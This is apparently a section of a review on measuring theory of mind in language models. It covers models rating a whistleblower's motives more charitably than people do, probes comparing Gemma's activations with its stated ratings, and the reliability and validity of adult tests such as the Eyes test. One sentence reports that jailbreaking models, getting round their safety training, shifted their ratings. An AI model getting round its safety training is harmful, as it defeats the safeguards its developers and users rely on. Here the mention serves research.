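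### Separate scores for emotion, intention and belief

Williams syndrome also shows why researchers should report results separately for different mental states. A total score that combined judging emotion from eyes with reasoning about false belief would hide the difference that Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan proposed. Tong and colleagues code each task in CogToM by the abilities it requires, which makes separate reporting easier for models. Some tasks require several abilities. Their story about flattery, for instance, tests both intentions and beliefs, so a wrong answer does not show which of the two the model misjudged. Tasks that require only one ability are more informative for separate reporting.

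Attributing a mental state to someone is also different from deciding whether something has a mind at all, and a single score for "over-attribution" would mix up the two. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) measured how much mind models attribute to various kinds of entity, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared their ratings with those of 500 people. Jailbreaking the models (getting round their safety training) moved their ratings closer to people's. The study also found that a model's theory of mind can be separated from its claims about its own mind.

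### Less malice and more virtue

Models can even attribute one intention too much and another too little. Wu and Shi (2026) studied this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, using a story in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. Dr Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. For each version of the story, models answered as 200 imaginary people, rating 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Shi compared these ratings with those of 867 real people from earlier studies.

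| Motive, when Dr Bauer reported the fraud | Gemma 4 12B compared with people | Four Claude models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 points higher | 0.59 to 1.59 points higher |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 points lower | 0.10 to 1.46 points lower |
| Wish to harm | 0.47 to 0.97 points lower | 0.08 to 1.71 points lower |

The Claude models included Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so this pattern is not limited to small or old models. The models also did not rate everyone favorably. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others.

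The gap was also large when nobody suggested any motives. In a similar story about an insurance company, 201 people explained in their own words why an employee had acted as he did. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving him a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Gemma could therefore attribute malice, but needed an explicit reason.

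Gemma might have represented a wish to harm internally and held it back because its training discouraged such answers. To test this, Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's activations how strongly it represents something. They trained the probes on short texts that state why someone acted, then put the probes' estimates and Gemma's ratings on the same scale. On this scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic:

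| Motive | Estimated from activations | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings of Dr Bauer for self-interest and the wish to harm did not differ significantly from what its activations would suggest, so there was no sign of a more suspicious view that the ratings left out. Its ratings for duty and concern for others were clearly higher than its activations would suggest. Asking Gemma to be more candid might therefore lower these inflated ratings, but it would probably not raise its low ratings for the wish to harm.

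These probes detect only one kind of pattern in the activations, and Wu and Shi could use them only on Gemma because the Claude models' weights are not public. There is also no correct answer to why the imaginary doctor reported a fraud. The results therefore show that models are more charitable than people, but not that the models are wrong, since people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers.

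## Reliability and validity of adult theory-of-mind tests

Nobody can check an answer about Dr Bauer's motives, because he does not exist. Most theory-of-mind tests for adults are also about invented people or strangers, but they come with an answer key, and researchers take a high score to mean that someone understands other people well. Psychologists judge whether a test justifies this by looking at several properties:

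- *Reliability* is the consistency of the scores. If people take a reliable test twice, a month apart, their scores put them in much the same order. People who get one question right should also tend to get the others right, which psychologists call internal consistency.
- A test has *convergent validity* if people who do well on it also do well on other tests of the same ability.
- It has *predictive validity* if its scores predict something outside the test, such as how well someone gets on with colleagues.
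- It has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way in different groups. Two people with the same ability then have the same chance of getting each question right, whichever group they belong to.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Measuring someone's head gives nearly the same result every time, but head size is a poor measure of intelligence. Petersen (2024), in *Validity*, adds that validity depends on how the scores are used, so the same scores can be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

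### Four tests given to people and models

Researchers developed the tests below mainly for clinical groups, such as autistic people and people with schizophrenia, and now often give them to language models. Strachan and colleagues used the last three in their 2024 comparison.

| Test | What the participant sees or hears | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes (the Eyes test) | 36 photographs of a person's eyes | Choose which of four words best describes what the person thinks or feels |
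| Strange Stories | Short stories in which someone lies, jokes, bluffs or speaks figuratively | Explain why the person said it |
| Faux pas test | Stories in which someone may have said something hurtful by accident | Say whether anyone said something they should not have, and what the speaker knew |
| Hinting task | Ten short exchanges in which one character drops a hint | Say what the character really meant |

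In an invented test item, Nadia comes home with heavy bags and tells her brother, "These weigh a ton." A participant who understands that she wants help gets two points. Otherwise, the experimenter adds a more obvious hint, and a correct answer then earns one point.

The hinting task is one of the best-supported adult theory-of-mind tests. *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* reports that it takes five to seven minutes, gives consistent scores and helps to predict patients' social competence. But its questions were less consistent in a recent study of an Asian sample, and its scores are hard to separate from those on tests of other abilities. The task may therefore predict social competence partly because it measures general thinking skills.

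### The case against the Eyes test

*Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used the Eyes test in more than 1,500 studies. It also describes how the test's developers made the answer key. They took the photographs from magazines and wrote the answer choices themselves. They then gave 40 questions to 225 people and kept the 36 for which at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one.

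The answer key therefore reflects majority opinion, which can vary between groups. In a Chinese study, more than 60% of participants chose a word that the key counted as wrong for one photograph, and fewer than 30% chose the keyed answer, so the researchers changed the key. In another study, participants described the mental states in their own words, without answer choices. Fewer than 10% of their descriptions were close in meaning to the official answer. People who take the standard version probably use the four answer choices to narrow down the possibilities, so their vocabulary also affects their scores.

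Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, gave the test to 484 American adults to find out whether its 36 questions measure a single ability. The average correlation between questions was only 0.08, and many pairs correlated negatively. "Cautious" is the right answer to two of the questions, but getting one right hardly predicted getting the other right (their correlation was also 0.08). On average, a single underlying ability explained 9% of the variation in answers to a question.

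Olderbak and colleagues still estimated the test's reliability at 0.75, which many psychologists would accept. The length of the test explains most of this. With *k* questions and an average correlation of *r* between them, a standard estimate is:

reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For 36 questions and a correlation of 0.08, this is 2.88 / 3.80, or about 0.76. With ten questions and the same correlation, it would be 0.47. Longer tests are more reliable because random errors average out. But a figure of 0.76 does not show that the questions all measure one ability, or that this ability is theory of mind.

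They also selected ten questions that fitted together better. In a second group of 210 people, scores on this short version correlated at 0.62 with vocabulary but only 0.29 with recognising emotions in whole faces.

Higgins and colleagues found similar problems in nine existing datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. No model with one, two or three underlying abilities accounted well for the answers. Internal consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 and fell below the usual minimum of 0.70 in three datasets. An earlier review led by Higgins in 2024 found that 63% of 1,461 studies using the test reported no evidence of its reliability or validity.

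### The defenders' reply

Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, object that a test is not invalid just because its users fail to report evidence of its validity. They also think the 2024 review focused too much on how the questions relate to each other and too little on how the scores relate to other measures. This second criticism is fair, since the questions in a general-knowledge quiz may have little in common, but the total can still show who knows more.

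There is some evidence that the Eyes test is reliable and valid. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a correlation of 0.49 between the Eyes test and the Short Story Task, the test about a Hemingway story that Jones and colleagues also gave to GPT-3. In *Development and validation of the Korean version of the Reading the Mind*, Lee, Nam and Hur (2020) found that the scores of 200 adults were stable over four weeks and that the questions formed three groups, about positive, negative and neutral states, but these groups did not fit the nine English-language datasets well.

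Lee, Nam and Hur also took as support for the test that its scores were unrelated to a questionnaire on understanding other people's perspectives and feelings. But Olderbak and colleagues had expected the test to be moderately related to such questionnaires. Unless researchers say in advance which result would count against a test, they can treat either result as support.

Another common argument for the test is that autistic adults score lower on it than non-autistic adults. *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy and Emotion Recognition?* takes this difference as a sign that the test measures core features of autism. But using the difference to show that the test measures theory of mind assumes that autistic adults have a poor theory of mind, which Gernsbacher and Yergeau dispute. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind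 in the Eyes Test* argues that if it is unclear what these tests measure, low scores are weak evidence that autistic adults have a poor theory of mind.

In *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024), Higgins and three co-authors stood by their recommendation to stop using the Eyes test as a measure of social cognition. They say Murphy and Hall defend it as a measure of emotion recognition, a narrower ability than theory of mind. Even if Murphy and Hall are right, a high score is little evidence that someone can reason about false beliefs.

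### How much of a low correlation is noise

Critics also argue that different tests of theory of mind give inconsistent results. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave various tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. The measures were unrelated in all three groups, according to *Lab Paper Accepted!*, a summary from Warnell's lab at Texas State University. Hayward and Homer (2017) had reported similar problems with tests for older children and adolescents.

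Unreliable tests can make a strong relationship look weak. If someone's score depends partly on lucky guesses, no other test can predict that part of it. Psychologists call this attenuation and calculate it as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the Eyes test has a reliability of 0.70 and a second test has a reliability of 0.60. Even if both tests measured exactly the same ability, they would correlate at only about 0.65, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.32, and an observed correlation of 0.10 would imply a true one of about 0.15.

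Noise can therefore turn a strong correlation into a moderate one, but not into one near zero unless the tests are extremely unreliable. If the Eyes test and the Short Story Task each had a reliability of 0.70, their observed correlation of 0.49 would imply a true one of 0.70. Both tests may also reward a large vocabulary, which would weaken this as evidence for the defenders because correcting for noise does not remove the shared influence. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval around the observed correlation runs from 0.28 to 0.68.

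Low correlations that remain after this correction could mean that "theory of mind" covers several abilities. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* proposes dividing it into more specific parts and then checking whether the tests of each part agree. If they do, the tests could still be valid measures of those parts, but researchers could no longer use one of them to measure theory of mind as a whole.

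Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, raises the possibility that theory-of-mind tests partly measure general cognitive ability, which would make people's scores on them correlate even if the tests had nothing else in common. Lilienfeld and Strother (2020) similarly warn that correlations between tests are not enough to establish what the tests measure, and that researchers should not infer what a test measures from its name.

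### Passing without representing another mind

In a more basic criticism, François Quesque and Yves Rossetti argued in 2020 that a theory-of-mind test should meet two conditions. Participants should be unable to pass without representing a mental state, and they should have to keep that state separate from their own. They concluded that most classic tests do not require participants to represent someone else's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state at all.

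A weakness of the Eyes test is that someone could learn to match narrowed eyes with "suspicious" in the same way as she learns that dark clouds go with "rain". Parts of the faux pas test have the same weakness, because a participant who knows that it is rude to insult a host's curtains can identify the faux pas without considering what Lisa, the guest, knew. The follow-up question about Lisa's knowledge is a better test, because the participant knows that the curtains are new and Lisa does not.

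Most adults who hear about Lisa probably do consider what she knew. But to find out whether someone *can* represent another person's knowledge, researchers should not rely on a question that can be answered with a rule of etiquette. This matters more for language models than for people, because nobody can assume that a model will represent Lisa's knowledge when it can answer without doing so.

### Assumptions that fail for models

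When psychologists interpret a person's score, one assumption they rarely need to state is that she has not seen the questions before. The Eyes test is free to download, and decades of articles discuss it and the other three tests, so a model may have been trained on both the questions and the answers. Hu and colleagues point out that new questions help only temporarily with commercial models, because developers may add them to later training data. The model would then look more sophisticated even though the way it computes its answers had not changed.

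Another assumption behind these tests is that the test-taker's memory is limited. A person who explains 13 different Strange Stories can hardly have memorised an answer to each, so she must have some general way of understanding them. A model with billions of parameters can store far more stories and explanations, including many very similar to those in the test, so its success is weaker evidence that it has a general way of understanding them.

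Psychologists also assume that related abilities go together. An adult who can explain a double bluff almost certainly knows that someone who has not looked in a drawer may not know what is in it, so psychologists don't test this. But GPT-5.1 did much worse on CogToM's See-Know task than on hidden emotions, so researchers need to test a model's simpler abilities separately.

Even reliability needs a different check for language models. A model that always gives its most probable answer will usually give the same one every time, so its retest correlation will be close to perfect. This shows only that the program is stable. A more informative check is to change the names, the wording or the order of the options and see whether the answers stay the same.

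### Measurement invariance between people and models

Suppose people get an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while a model gets the easy one right 60% of the time and the hard one 90%. Both average 75%, but the model does not have the same ability as an average person, because the question that is harder for people is easier for the model and no single scale of ability describes both. Invariance can also fail between groups of people, as shown by the Chinese participants who chose a different word for one photograph.

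The faux pas test showed a failure of this kind, because GPT-4 lost points by not committing to an answer. The question measured GPT-4's caution as well as its social understanding, while people's scores seem to have depended less on caution. A model and a person with the same score on this test may therefore differ a great deal in how well they understand what speakers know.

To test for invariance properly, researchers need answers to each question from many members of both groups. This is easy with people, but it is unclear what should count as a member of the group "language models". A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people. Different models are a better choice, although many share training text and some are versions of each other.

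### What a perfect score shows

Mean scores on the Eyes test range from about 24.5 to 27.7 out of 36 in the nine datasets, so a model with full marks would agree with the official key far more often than people do. Such a model would more likely have learned the key, or the kind of word the test's developers preferred, than be extraordinarily good at reading eyes. The key records what most of 225 British participants chose, and it has been online for years.

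If five models all get every Strange Story right, the test also cannot show which understands people best, and their scores cannot correlate with other measures because they do not vary. GPT-4's perfect score on the Italian Strange Stories, for example, did not predict its trouble with the faux pas test.

Developers and researchers often respond to high scores by making the questions harder. Hu and colleagues warn that stories designed to make models fail can require other kinds of reasoning, so the harder test may measure theory of mind less well than the original.

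### Validating a test for models

Rivière and colleagues cite several articles on whether tests of mentalizing in language models measure what they are meant to, including Anna Ivanova's 2025 article on evaluating the models' cognitive abilities. Good results from people do not establish that the tests are valid for models, so researchers would have to validate them again using models.

Researchers could start with Quesque and Rossetti's conditions and write stories in which the right answer depends on a mental state that differs from the reader's own knowledge. Each story would need a true-belief version. For open models, they could also search the training data for the stories, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did.

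To examine convergent validity, researchers could give several such tests to many models and see whether the same models do well on all of them. But Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that scores on 12 tests of reasoning and knowledge were positively correlated across 591 language models, and that larger models tended to do better overall. Two tests of belief would therefore probably correlate even if neither measured theory of mind. If they do measure it, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with, say, a test of algebra.

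This requires many models. With the 22 models in CogToM, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.70. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent, which is unlikely when several come from the same developer.

Rivière and colleagues suggest that a model's development can provide similar evidence. Their results for Olmo2 13B were mixed. The model learned to follow events before beliefs, as it should, but it confused what the two characters knew.

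Predictive validity may be the most useful property of a test for people who rely on language models. Suppose a company wants an assistant that detects when an employee has missed a decision. Researchers could test a range of models on stories about who knows what, then have each one write updates for a team in which some members had missed a meeting. If higher-scoring models more often explained the decision to those members, the company would have good reason to use the test when choosing an assistant, even if psychologists still disagreed about whether it measured theory of mind.
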